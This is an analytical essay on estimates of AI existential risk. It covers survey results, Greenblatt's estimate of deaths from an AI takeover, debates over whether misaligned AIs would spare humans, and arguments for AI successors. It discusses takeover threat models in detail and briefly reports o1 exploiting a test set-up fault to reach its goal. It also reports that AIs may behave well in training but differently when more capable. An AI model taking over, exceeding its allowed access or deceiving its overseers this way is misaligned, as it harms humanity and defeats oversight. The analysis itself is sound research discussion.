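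AI Impacts asked nearly everyone it surveyed in 2023 to suppose that high-level machine intelligence will exist, meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. Respondents then divided 100% probability among five kinds of long-run impact on humanity, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for extremely bad was 5% and the mean was 9%. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a median of 2% for a similar question that a different team asked researchers in 2019.

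Many respondents also received one of three more specific questions. The basic version asked how likely advances in AI are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Another asked how likely people's inability to control advanced AI systems is to cause the same outcome, and the last added a 100-year deadline to the basic version. All three could cover the preserved humans future, where AIs rule and billions of people live on. The basic wording could also cover a dictator who uses obedient AIs to disempower everybody else.

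The Forecasting Research Institute asked about extinction separately in its 2022 tournament of subject experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions). It counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people were left. For extinction caused by AI by 2100, the median superforecaster gave 0.38% and the median AI expert 3%. For an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 2.13% and 12%. An AI takeover that killed no one would count towards neither. Individual answers on AI extinction varied widely, with the middle 90% running from about one in a million to 37% after excluding seven people who answered exactly zero.

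In February 2026, the organisers of a Summit on Existential Security asked attendees, who included AI safety leaders, for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The 59 who agreed to share their answers gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. The question does not mention AI, so a nuclear war that killed everyone would also count. The attendees were also a selected group, and one commenter on the results guessed that the kind of people invited represent about 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety.

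An audience at a Harvard event gave still higher answers. The organisers adapted AI Impacts' basic question, adding the word "unimpeded" in brackets. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean answer of 50.5% before the event.

| Who answered | Event | Median | Mean | Outcomes included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,704 AI researchers, 2023 | "Extremely bad" impact of high-level machine intelligence | 5% | 9% | Whatever the respondent considers extremely bad |
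| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% | Extinction and disempowerment |
| 661 AI researchers, 2023 | Inability to control AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 10% | 19.4% | Extinction and disempowerment, if through loss of control |
| 655 AI researchers, 2023 | AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% | Extinction and disempowerment |
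| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | – | Extinction |
| AI experts, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% | – | Extinction |
| 59 summit attendees, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% | 34.1% | Extinction and disempowerment, from any cause |
| Harvard audience | "Unimpeded" AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 40–60% | 50.5% | Extinction and disempowerment |

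Only the tournament's question separates extinction from other outcomes. None of the questions separates out AI takeover, and none measures partial loss of value. The mediocre human future would not count towards any of the figures unless a respondent considered it extremely bad.

The means are higher than the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high answers. In the 2023 survey, half the researchers put the combined risk at 5% or less, so the 16.2% mean is well above the typical researcher's estimate. The results also depend on who is surveyed. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a group of forecasters, three-quarters of whom gave more than a 10% chance to "extremely bad" outcomes, while 38% of AI Impacts' sample gave 10% or more.

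Some surveys ask about policy instead of probabilities. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports on a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. They could favour this because they fear extinction, loss of control or something less drastic.

### An estimate from reference classes

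Another way to estimate risk, besides asking people, is to start from how often comparable events have happened. Freitas-Groff tries this for superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI) in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), hosted on the website of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The comparisons use reference classes, which are sets of past events that the arrival of superhuman AI might resemble. Freitas-Groff separately estimates the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2070 and the share of humanity's present resources that AI should be expected to control.

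The averages range from about 0.03% to 4% for extinction, depending on how Freitas-Groff combines the classes, and from about 16% to 26% for control. The extinction averages are lower because powerful newcomers have tended to take resources more often than they have wiped out whoever held them. For example, governments and corporations control an estimated 20% of resources on average across several measures, but they have not exterminated individuals.

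The arrival of humans is a more worrying precedent than known threats such as asteroids and supernovas. Measures of the share of species that die out when a much more intelligent one appears average 6.7%, with a maximum of 67%, while the known threats give an average chance of human extinction of about 0.005%. Someone who thinks AI resembles a new species should therefore be far more worried than someone who thinks it resembles an asteroid.

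Past inventions show how much the extinction figures depend on assumptions. None has ever killed everyone, but a record of no extinctions doesn't prove that the risk is zero. Freitas-Groff starts from a standard statistical assumption, a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior, under which the estimated risk from the next threatening invention after *n* harmless ones is

0.5 / (*n* + 1)

The estimate depends mainly on what counts as a threatening invention, which Freitas-Groff decides subjectively. It is 0.61%, the lowest figure in that class, if there have been 81 such inventions, and about 6%, close to the highest, if there have been only seven.

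The control figure is an expected share, not a probability of AI takeover. An expected share of 20% could mean a one in five chance that AIs control everything, or certainty that they control a fifth. The figure also includes AIs that do exactly what their owners want, since one of the measures is how much work machines could automate. The exercise gives more reason to expect AI to gain a lot of control than to expect it to kill everyone, but it is much weaker evidence of how often that control would be hostile.

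### What a combined question hides

Two people can give the same answer to a question that covers several outcomes and still disagree about how likely each outcome is. Suppose one assigns 19% to extinction and 1% to disempowerment with survivors, while the other assigns 1% to extinction and 19% to disempowerment. Both would answer 20% to a combined question, though the first thinks extinction is 19 times as likely as the second does.

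News coverage can make an estimate of loss of control look like an estimate of extinction. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) presents Christiano's statement of September 2026 as support for a warning about human extinction. Christiano's 15% estimate was for irreversible loss of control, though he may well take extinction seriously.

People can also appear to disagree when they don't. Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has put p(doom) at about 12% and extinction by 2050 at 9% or more. Christiano's 46% for an irreversibly damaged future is nearly four times Buterin's 12%. But Christiano's numbers are consistent with a probability of extinction of up to 20%, so the two might agree on extinction alone. They disagree more clearly about what a bad future would be like, since extinction makes up at least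 three-quarters of Buterin's estimate and at most 43% of Christiano's.

Lists of p(doom) values encourage readers to compare estimates of different outcomes. PauseAI's *List of p(doom) values* warns that people use different definitions and often give no time span. Its entry for Buterin refers specifically to AI takeover, while its entry for Hinton refers to extinction in the next 30 years if AI is unregulated. Its entry for machine learning researchers is the 5% median from AI Impacts' 2022 survey. Ranking the entries would therefore tell readers very little about who is most worried.

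Readers may be unable to correct for a difference in definitions even when they notice it. In a discussion of *Existential risk from AI survey results*, one commenter compared the survey's answers with those from an earlier conference on global catastrophic risks. The conference attendees had estimated only the chance of extinction by 2100 from superintelligent AI, which excludes later catastrophes and ones with survivors. The commenter doubted that this explained the whole gap between the two sets of answers, but could only guess how likely the attendees would have considered a broader range of outcomes.

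Averages are even harder to interpret when respondents understand the same words differently. One summit attendee did not count disempowerment if human preferences, after reflection, still had a major influence on the future. Another counted only futures where few or none of our values survive. A third put extinction below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment had a significant chance of happening, and added that it might not make the future bad.

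Suppose everyone at the summit had agreed on 10% for extinction, 10% for grim disempowerment and 20% for disempowerment that leaves people's values intact. Those who counted extinction and only grim disempowerment would answer 20%, and those who counted extinction and both kinds of disempowerment would answer 40%. If the group were evenly split, the average would be 30%, which matches neither answer. The spread would look like a dispute about the future, although people differed only in which outcomes they counted.

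An analyst can't work out the median for each outcome from the median for both combined. If three respondents give extinction 0%, 5% and 10%, and disempowerment with survivors 10%, 0% and 0%, respectively, the median is 5% for extinction and 0% for disempowerment, but the median of their combined answers (10%, 5% and 10%) is 10%. Means do add up when the outcomes can't both happen, so a survey can ask about each outcome separately and add the means to report a total.

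### Whether wording changes the answers

AI Impacts' three specific questions provide a reasonable test of whether wording affects answers, because each respondent saw only one. Inability to control AI is just one way for AI advances to cause extinction or disempowerment, so the question about control should get answers no higher than the basic question. Its answers were higher, with a mean of 19.4% against 16.2% and a median of 10% against 5%. If the wording made no difference, a gap in means that large would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred, given the sample sizes and the spread of answers. The order was the same in 2022, with means of 20.5% and 15.7%. Mentioning loss of control probably makes the outcome seem more likely by bringing a specific story to mind.

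The mean estimate was 16.2% without the 100-year deadline and 14.4% with it, and the median was 5% in both cases. A deadline should lower the estimate, but this difference is small enough to be due to chance.

The gap between "extremely bad" (mean 9%) and extinction or disempowerment (mean 16.2%) is more puzzling. If everyone considered permanent disempowerment extremely bad, the mean for the broader "extremely bad" category should be at least nearly as high. In a discussion of *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition*, a reader suggested that the answers are consistent if some people think severe disempowerment is good. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* instead suggests that most of the probability for "extremely bad" may be for extinction or disempowerment, because the medians are so close. AI Impacts could have settled this by asking about extinction alone.

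How people enter their answers can have a far larger effect. In research by the Forecasting Research Institute, college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of almost a million depending on how the researchers asked. The estimates were much lower when people first saw example odds for other unlikely events. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* discusses this result as a possible problem for its own figures. The effect on AI researchers is probably smaller, because they are more used to numbers than most graduates and those who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher estimates. But even a much smaller effect could be larger than the difference between 5% and 10%.

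The Harvard result is weaker evidence about wording because the audience chose to attend, picked from ranges instead of typing numbers, and answered more than two years after the AI researchers did. The word "unimpeded" could still make a large difference. In 2023 Christiano estimated a 15% chance that human-built AIs take over, allowing for people's efforts to prevent it. He said the chance would be more like 50% if no one tried to avoid takeover.

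Researchers can also make mistakes when they report results. *Introducing LEAP* describes a regular panel of AI experts run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The institute asked panellists what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" progress scenario. The average answer was 23%, which the institute first reported as the probability the experts gave to rapid progress. But someone who is certain that progress will be slow might still expect 23% of colleagues to call it rapid. After readers objected, the institute changed the report to match the question.

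Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes critics' objections to the combined wording. Respondents may also be unsure what "disempowerment" covers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) finds that many AI experts have had limited exposure to the main ideas of AI safety.

These comparisons vary the cause, the deadline, the sample or the way of answering. None removes "or disempowerment" from the question while keeping everything else the same, so nobody knows how much of AI Impacts' 5% median is extinction. The tournament suggests that people would give extinction alone a lower probability, as they should, but it had different participants and a different deadline.

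### Questions that would keep the outcomes apart

A very low estimate of extinction can have several explanations. One writer who believed that the AI researcher Joshua Achiam gave about a one in a million chance to misaligned AI killing everyone by 2032 wanted to know where the low number came from. Achiam might doubt that such powerful AI will exist by then, or that it could take over, or that it would kill everyone if it did. A survey can find out by asking about the steps one at a time. Four questions, all with the same deadline, would be enough to separate the outcomes:

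1. What is the probability that no human being is left alive?
2. What is the probability that AI systems acting against their developers' intentions have gained effectively all power, whether or not anyone survives?
3. If such a takeover happens, what is the probability that no human being is left alive?
4. If humans survive, what is the probability that the future permanently falls below a stated share of the achievable value? Respondents should answer separately for futures with and without a takeover, and name the moral view they are using.

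Estimates of extinction and AI takeover need an agreed rule for borderline cases, such as uploads and AIs that take over gradually. All estimates should account for the precautions people are likely to take. Researchers can also ask for estimates that assume no precautions, but should report them separately.

The hypothetical forecaster with the five example futures would answer 10%, 20% and 40% to the first three questions. Multiplying 20% by 40% gives 8% for AI replacement. Subtracting that 8% from the 20% leaves 12% for preserved humans, and subtracting it from the 10% leaves 2% for the empty world. Humans survive without a takeover in the other 78%. If the forecaster gives a 64% chance that such a future falls short of the stated share, the mediocre human future gets 50% and the near-best future gets 28%.

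## Would an AI takeover kill everyone?

The chance that a takeover ends in extinction connects the two most common kinds of AI risk estimate. Shlegeris took his 25% figure for this chance from a colleague, Ryan Greenblatt, who explained it step by step in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). Greenblatt calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative, and thinks the answer should barely change what anyone does. But he finds it implausible that a takeover would almost certainly kill everyone.

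### What Greenblatt counts

Greenblatt uses much the same definition of takeover as above, but leaves out cases where the AIs get their power by paying people for it and mostly honor the deal. He also leaves out cases where a human group other than the developers controls the AIs, or where uploads hold an appreciable share of the power.

Greenblatt defines extinction as every human in the universe dying within 300 years of the takeover and because of it. If AIs kept a human population going for 350 years and then let it die, he would count that as survival. He doesn't count uploading as death if the person consented or would accept the result on reflection. But he does count people as dead if AIs change them so much without their consent that they are effectively someone else, for example by rewiring every brain to approve of the AIs.

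Greenblatt's definition of extinction differs in two ways from the one used so far, that no human being is left alive. He counts humanity as extinct if everyone has been rewired, even though their bodies are still alive, but not if people live on as contented uploads after the last biological human is gone.

### How people would die

Greenblatt expects that if AIs held all the power and had no reason to keep humans alive, everyone would die, most likely as a side effect of industry. AIs that expanded their factories as fast as they could might boil the oceans, strip the biosphere for energy and materials, or take the planet apart. Soares points out that AIs could kill everyone without touching the Earth, because it would freeze if they enclosed the Sun to collect its light.

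People could also die in the takeover itself. An AI that is only slightly stronger than its opponents has more reason to kill, because it can't be confident of winning otherwise. If its victory is incomplete, it might kill most of the survivors to stay in power. Soares adds that people who have built one superintelligence could build another, which gives the winner a reason to get rid of them. Failed takeover attempts by other AIs could also kill many people, perhaps with a pandemic. But an AI might avoid killing because it needs human allies for a while.

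Finally, an AI might want to harm people. Humans feature heavily in AI training, so a system could end up with preferences about humans, and killing or altering them might satisfy those preferences. Greenblatt thinks this is unlikely, because an AI that reflected on its preferences would probably settle on something less specific than the condition of the people now alive.

### The cost of sparing people

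Greenblatt estimates that, for AIs that were going to spread through space, keeping people alive would probably delay the expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year, and would use well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually use. The fraction is so small because the expansion would go on for billions of years, and a month is less than a ten-billionth of a billion years. Preserving the Earth's environment would take more resources than keeping people in shelters, but probably still less than a billionth. Keeping people only as uploads might take a trillionth.

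But even if AIs could easily spare humanity, that doesn't help if they don't want to. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superintelligence would kill everyone, makes this point in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* against the claim that the solar system is so big that superintelligences will have no use for the Earth. He imagines AIs that surround the Sun with a shell of collectors. To leave a hole for the Earth's daylight, they would have to give up about 0.000000045% of the Sun's output. The same share of the French businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77, and Arnault won't send somebody $77 just because he can easily afford it.

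Trade wouldn't solve the problem either. Under the economic law of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is worse at producing everything. But the weaker party's work may still be worth less than the land and sunlight it uses. Horses could still pull carts after the car arrived, but their work was often no longer worth the cost of feeding them.

Commenters objected that Arnault has given about $100 million to charity, and that the essay ignores Christiano's reasons for expecting AIs to care a little about people. But Yudkowsky argues only against the claim that the solar system's size alone will protect us, and that argument succeeds. He also notes that eight billion human bodies run on about 800 gigawatts, a small fraction of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, so an AI that cared about people could support them even in a small solar system.

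Greenblatt gives three reasons why an AI that cared slightly about people might still let them die. First, it might be impatient, so that a month's delay now matters far more to it than a billionth of its eventual resources. Impatient AIs are also less likely to take over, since much of the reward comes late, and more likely to accept a deal from humans. Second, several AIs might be competing in an industrial race, and any that slowed down to protect people could lose a large part of its share. Third, an AI might never get round to protecting people. People and organisations are very bad at acting on tiny priorities unrelated to their other work, even those that take few resources, although AIs running a vast industrial project might be better at it.

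A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay describes a related problem. An AI might be willing to pay one dollar for a person's survival, but once other AIs have begun dismantling the Earth, air, food and a protected place to live would cost more than that.

### Greenblatt's arithmetic

Greenblatt puts the chance that AIs have at least a small motive to keep people alive at about 85%, and the chance that a small motive isn't enough at about 20%. The chance that the motive exists and is enough is therefore 0.85 × 0.80, or 68%. He also sees a 30% chance of a much stronger motive, which lowers the chance of failure to perhaps 15% and raises the result to 0.85 × 0.85, or 72%. Some AIs may not want to expand quickly at all, which raises the result to about 75%. In the other 25% of takeovers, industrial expansion kills a large share of humanity. He guesses, without giving a derivation, that everyone dies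 in 15% of all takeovers.

| Cause of death | Chance that it kills everyone | Greenblatt's other estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a high fraction die; about 30% of people die on average |
| Active wish to harm | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself | 5%, if expansion does not kill everyone | About 25% of people die on average, on the same condition |
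| All causes | About 25% | About 50% of people die on average |

Greenblatt's total of 25% is rounded up. The three chances of extinction sum to 24%, but the 5% applies only to the 85% of takeovers in which expansion spares somebody, so it adds just over 4 points. The total is therefore about 23%, or slightly less if the wish to harm sometimes occurs in worlds where everyone would have died anyway.

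To estimate expected deaths, he combines the 25% chance of extinction with an estimate that about 35% of people die in the other 75% of cases. Those cases add about 26% (0.75 × 35%) to the 25%, for a total of 51%. The 35% is consistent with his other figures, which imply that, outside the extinction cases, expansion kills roughly 16% of people, the takeover itself kills 21%, and a wish to harm might add 3%. If these risks are independent, 64% of people survive (0.84 × 0.79 × 0.97) and 36% die.

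Expected deaths of 50% are an average over very different outcomes, while Christiano's estimate of about 50% is the probability that a takeover kills billions. The two men broadly agree, but their figures measure different things.

The result depends heavily on the 85%. One commenter on Greenblatt's notes accepted the structure of the argument but gave at most a 10% to 15% chance that AIs would have even a small motive. The commenter argued that getting an AI to care about humans in the right way would take so much skill that developers who had it would have prevented the takeover. Replacing 85% with 15% lowers the chance that the motive both exists and is sufficient from 72% to 13%, so most takeovers would kill most people.

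### Would AIs care at all?

Christiano and Soares debated this at length online. Christiano used "kindness" narrowly, to mean spending at least a little on what weak existing beings want, without making big sacrifices for them. He thinks humanity would spend well over a millionth of its resources on this, so anyone confident that AIs would spend less than a trillionth must expect them to be a million times less kind than the only intelligent species anyone has observed.

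Christiano gives several reasons why AIs might resemble us in this. Minds have many preferences, so there are many chances for kindness to be one of them. Selection is unlikely to remove a preference that takes almost no resources to satisfy. Developers also train AI systems to imitate people, many of whom are kind, and reward the systems for treating people well.

Yudkowsky replies that human kindness came from a series of accidents that AI training won't repeat. For instance, our ancestors needed to trade favours, and they understood others by imagining themselves in their place. Christiano thinks a long list of causes makes kindness look less special. Humans might be a freak case if a single accident had produced it, but if ten different things contributed, other minds probably have some contributing causes of their own. He finds one version of the objection compelling. Evolution shaped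 human kindness while our ancestors were not very clever, whereas developers will keep training AIs after they become very clever, and if kindness is a serious handicap in that training, it will eventually disappear. Christiano accepts that such arguments could lower the chance of kindness to 50% or somewhat less, but not close to zero.

Soares prefers the word "pseudokindness", because many things that fit Christiano's description would not help anyone. He agrees that if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on people in precisely the right way, people alive today would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future. But he argues that an AI might satisfy people's preferences by granting their wishes, which only the most careful people would survive. It would also have to decide what a baby wants, including whether the baby wants to grow up.

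Soares doubts that humans are kind in Christiano's sense either. He thinks that if we met a young alien civilisation, we would teach it the meaning of friendship instead of giving it what it asked for. An AI's willingness to spend a trillionth of its resources on creatures like us would not protect us from this kind of interference, because the AI might find some other creature it would rather spend that share on.

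Christiano replied that ordinary people who try to help somebody ask what that person wants, and stop if the person considers the help as bad as murder. They can do this without a full theory of what would be best for the person. In response, Soares became slightly more open to the idea that a misaligned AI would keep people and warp them in some direction it preferred, instead of killing them. Greenblatt considers sufficiently severe warping to be death, so both possibilities could count the same in his estimate. Under the simpler definition, that no human being is left alive, only killing everyone would be extinction.

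Oliver Habryka, who joined the discussion, doubted that kindness would survive much reflection. He thought a mind that reflected hard on its values might see no reason to favour existing creatures over better ones it could create. Christiano thought this described utilitarians much better than it described most people.

Christiano's argument seems to support the claim that people would survive better than the claim that they would have good lives. Leaving people alone requires much less understanding of them than making their lives go well, and most of Soares's examples are of help that goes wrong. But the evidence for kindness in powerful minds comes only from humans, and nobody knows how much of that kindness depends on being an evolved social animal.

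### The position of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Soares answer yes in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Resources for Chapter 5*, part of the book's online supplement, lists two central points: humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem, and AI is unlikely to care about us even a small amount.

Another part of the supplement to If Anyone Builds It, *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, supposes for the sake of argument that an AI picks up millions of preferences, including one for free people getting what they want. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the other preferences to distort this one. Just as people who love nature might still remove the parasites that eat animals alive if they could, an AI that wanted to preserve humans would probably want to change them. It might build people a small world that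 fulfils their wishes for revenge along with their better wishes, or hold them to the values of the 2020s forever. It might decide that all animals count almost equally as people, and build a paradise for nematode worms because they are the most numerous.

Yudkowsky and Soares offer these examples as illustrations and don't expect an AI to come even that close to caring about people. But people are still alive in several of them, so the examples better support the claim that slight concern would lead to a bad future than the claim that everyone would die. The title is right only if AIs have no effective concern for people, or have a kind of concern that leads to people's deaths.

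### Payment from outside

AIs that cared nothing for people might still spare them if another party offered something in return. That party could be an alien civilisation that the AIs meet later, or someone they never meet, through what philosophers call acausal trade, in which each party acts on a prediction of what the other would do. Greenblatt includes both possibilities in his 85%. He thinks it would be enough if a tiny fraction of powerful civilisations used a modest share of their resources this way, provided that the AI wants what they offer.

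Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, proposes that if humanity succeeds in aligning AI and settles much of the universe, it should run many simulations of societies about to build powerful AI. The simulations would be realistic enough to fool an AI that has just taken over. If the AI commits to leaving people alone on their planet, the simulators would reveal themselves and give it ten real planets. If it harms people, or tries to find out whether it is in a simulation before committing, the best it could expect is a server to run on.

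An AI that has just taken over in the real world can't be sure which situation it is in. Let *p* be its probability of being in a simulation. If it wants as many planets as possible and each is worth the same to it, sparing people gains ten planets with probability *p* and costs one planet with probability 1 − *p*. The deal is worth taking if

10*p* > 1 − *p*

which is true whenever *p* is above 1/11, or about 9%.

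Soares had raised several objections to trades of this kind. The civilisations that survive might be too rare to offer enough to save the others. They wouldn't know what a particular AI wanted, since one might value paperclips and another gold obelisks. They might also prefer to use their resources for themselves. Matolcsi replies that the simulators don't have to copy any particular real AI and need only create AIs that can't tell whether they are in a simulation. On the last objection, Matolcsi promises to contribute personally, but admits that a total utilitarian should reject the deal because it gives away more planets than it saves.

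Soares answered that a real AI might still recognise that it wasn't in a simulation. Simulators could invent so many different AIs that any particular real one might find it extremely unlikely that somebody had simulated an AI just like itself. Matolcsi didn't see how a newly built AI could know enough about the real universe to judge this. They didn't settle the point, which matters because the scheme fails if *p* is one in a trillion.

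Soares and Yudkowsky consider a simpler version more plausible, in which an AI stores scans of human brains in case aliens want to buy them. People would have survived in Greenblatt's sense only if they would accept such an existence on reflection. Outsiders might also want something much worse for us. Greenblatt mentions that AIs could pressure others with threats against humans, which could lead to outcomes worse than death.

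### Few deaths or nearly everyone

Levin, another writer on AI, accepts much of Greenblatt's approach but thinks intermediate death tolls are far less likely. In estimates posted in 2026, which cover superintelligence in general and not only takeovers, Levin gives a 29% chance that humans go extinct or survive only as a tiny remnant in something like a zoo, an 8% chance that between 1% and 99% of people die, and a 63% chance that fewer than 1% die.

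Levin's main reason is that people would fight back. If they saw the oceans beginning to boil, they would resist desperately, and would either stop the AI early or be wiped out as a threat. An AI whose industry killed billions by accident but left the rest alive would have to care enough about people to take power without killing them, but too little to mind the deaths that followed. Levin also argues that defences tend to hold until they suddenly collapse. Hospitals keep deaths low in a pandemic until they are full, and an army protects civilians until it loses. Similarly, most air accidents kill nobody, but about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board.

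Levin puts expected deaths at about 89% if there is a takeover. That figure follows if the takeovers are the 29% and the 8%, and the 8% group loses half its people on average, since (29 + 4) / 37 is about 89%. On this reading, none of the 63% of futures in which hardly anyone dies involves a takeover, so the preserved humans future would have zero probability. If 10 of those 63 percentage points were takeovers, expected deaths given a takeover would fall to about 33 / 47, or 70%.

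The argument about resistance is most convincing for AIs that people could still hurt. A far stronger AI could disarm people without killing them, and might then have little to fear from leaving them alive. The 89% also isn't a probability of extinction, because the 29% includes futures with a small number of survivors.

### What current models can show

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the AI safety community has no standard argument for critics to answer. The arguments about what would happen to people after a takeover are specific enough to answer, but existing AI systems provide only weak evidence for or against them.

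Yudkowsky cites a 2024 security test of OpenAI's o1 model. The model's task was to break into some software and retrieve a hidden text, but a fault stopped the software from starting. The model scanned the network, found another mistake in the set-up, and used it to start a new copy of the software that printed the text. Yudkowsky concludes that training on hard problems produces AIs that use every means available, which is a reason to expect that some AI would take all the sunlight. The test is some evidence of persistence at an assigned task, but almost none about whether an AI that had taken over would leave people alive.

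Good behaviour is weak evidence too. If Anyone Builds It warns that an AI that acts nicely 95% of the time isn't necessarily 95% nice, because it may behave differently when it is cleverer and has far more options. The agent that went to the coin's old location is a small-scale example of how a goal can fit the training and still be wrong. Levin argues that when current AIs defy people, they have usually lapsed into a delusional or malicious persona, and therefore expects that some AIs would kill people even if doing so greatly harmed their own interests. This gives reason to doubt calculations that assume a rational AI, including the one about ten planets, but today's lapses may have little in common with those of a superintelligence.

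Experiments could test Christiano's concession by training models in settings where kindness is a handicap and checking whether any kindness remains. But they would struggle to detect the amounts that matter. A model that would give up a billionth of its resources to keep people alive could behave the same in a million tests as a model that would give up nothing.

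## Cosmopolitan views of a future run by AIs

If AIs took over, the survival of people on Earth would be only part of what mattered, because the AIs would also control everything beyond Earth. They might fill other star systems with something wonderful or something worthless. On the cosmopolitan view, a future with few or no humans could still be valuable, depending on what the AIs did, but people who share the view disagree sharply about what that would be.

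### Three claims about AIs

Someone with sympathy for AIs might believe any of these:

1. AIs can be moral patients, meaning beings whose interests matter for their own sake.
2. A future that follows the goals of AIs can be good.
3. Whatever AIs choose to do with the future is good.

The claim about moral patients is the easiest to defend. According to *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, machines with conscious experiences, desires and the ability to make their own decisions could matter in their own right, and might keep benefiting from extra resources long after a human would have stopped. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that if developers create AIs that deserve moral consideration, it will be extremely hard to align them without mistreating them.

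A being can deserve good treatment without being fit to run the universe. Many people think pigs matter morally without wanting to put them in charge. Human sadists are also moral patients, but a galaxy arranged to their taste would be horrible. Writing about AI successors in 2018, Christiano worried that compassionate people would start by arguing for AI welfare and end up arguing that we should be happy with whatever AIs do. He thought an AI's preferences matter far more for the long-run future than whether it is a moral patient.

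A single counterexample refutes the claim that whatever AIs choose is good, and the usual one is an AI that turns galaxies into paperclips. Most people who welcome AI successors accept this example but reply that real AIs won't want anything so pointless. That is a prediction about AI systems, so moral argument alone can't establish it.

### The case for AI successors

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec described intelligent machines as our children. As Pressman reports the argument, Moravec thinks we should be indifferent to machines replacing us, because competition will push human and machine minds alike towards whatever form works best, and minds will keep a human shape only briefly in any case. This assumes that competition is strong enough to erase the difference between starting with humans and starting with machines. Pressman doubts that, and expects superhuman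 planners that began as humans to steer the future somewhere else. Even if Moravec is right, the argument shows only that the two futures would end up alike, and both could be bad.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in a 2025 interview that succession by AIs or by augmented humans is inevitable. He gave four reasons: no single authority speaks for humanity, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. Sutton thinks we can choose to see these successors as our offspring and be proud of them. However, his four reasons are all predictions, and someone could accept them and still be appalled by the succession.

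Christiano has sketched moral premises that he thinks critics of Soares, such as Sutton and the economist Robin Hanson, are more likely to hold. Humans and AIs will probably want different things, and from a human point of view it would be better if humans got their way. But we shouldn't make enormous sacrifices for that, or keep AIs as slaves forever, because we wouldn't want to be treated that way if our positions were reversed. We have also benefited from earlier changes in values that our ancestors might have preferred to prevent. This is a much better argument than an appeal to inevitability. The comparison with our ancestors is its weak point, because we inherited their kind of brain, whereas an AI's values could differ from ours far more than ours differ from a medieval peasant's.

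Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, goes further and argues that we should bring about our own extinction. The argument has three main premises:

1. If we can make the world much better for those who come after us, and doing so costs us fairly little, morality gives us a strong reason to do it.
2. Before long, we will plausibly be able to create artificial beings with whatever physical and mental traits we choose.
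3. Replacing our species with such beings, and devoting the planet's resources to them, could produce a significantly better world.

A person-affecting view could block the argument at the start, since the artificial beings won't exist unless we make them. Even without this objection, the second premise requires a lot, because if we could choose every trait of our successors, we would already have solved the problem of giving AIs the goals we want. Shiller's argument therefore offers no support for letting misaligned AIs take over, and very little for building powerful AIs that nobody knows how to shape.

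People can welcome artificial successors without wanting to get rid of humans. Danaher's *Why we should create artificial offspring* argues that creating beings with a mix of human and non-human qualities could make our own lives more meaningful, partly because human-like lives would continue after we die. The argument only works if the successors resemble us in some ways, and it gives no reason to hasten the end of humanity.

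Daniel Faggella, an entrepreneur who writes about the long-term purpose of AI, sets a stricter standard with his idea of a "worthy successor", an AI so capable and morally valuable that we would gladly let it, instead of humanity, determine the future. Faggella wants it to be conscious and to keep developing new abilities and new kinds of value. The proposal assumes that humans are not the highest possible form of value, and that many of the AIs we might build would be no improvement. Someone who accepts both premises has a reason to be careful about which AI gets built, even if they don't mind humanity eventually handing over control.

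Yudkowsky holds a similar view. In an interview with Faggella, he described a good future as one with "conscious beings who care about each other who are having fun", without mentioning humans. He and Faggella can agree on what would make a successor worthwhile but disagree on how likely we are to get one.

### Why broad sympathy might not appear by itself

Soares says he would count a future full of strange minds enjoying strange kinds of fun as a win, though critics often take him to be defending human tastes, such as a liking for vanilla ice cream. He argues that the wish for all kinds of minds to flourish is itself a human value. We might wish an alien ant-queen well, for example, without her caring about the welfare of humans or anyone else.

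A cosmopolitan need not give equal weight to every goal. Soares imagines ant-people who are about to wipe out the Fuzzies, a gentler species that hasn't yet developed advanced technology. A cosmopolitan should care about both species and protect the Fuzzies, ideally by bargaining with the ant-people. Averaging the two species' wishes would mean caring less about the Fuzzies to compromise with ant-people who don't care about them at all. The right kind of concern is therefore quite specific, and Soares thinks a randomly chosen intelligent species would be unlikely to have it.

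AIs might still develop sympathy if they grow up among other agents and do better by cooperating. Soares replies that an agent can get these benefits without sympathy, such as by building a reputation for honesty, making its thoughts easy for others to check, or merging with potential allies. Even if training produced some kindness, the AI might later discard it. For example, an AI that was kind only to people it could see might notice the inconsistency and resolve it by dropping the kindness, whereas a person might extend it to everyone.

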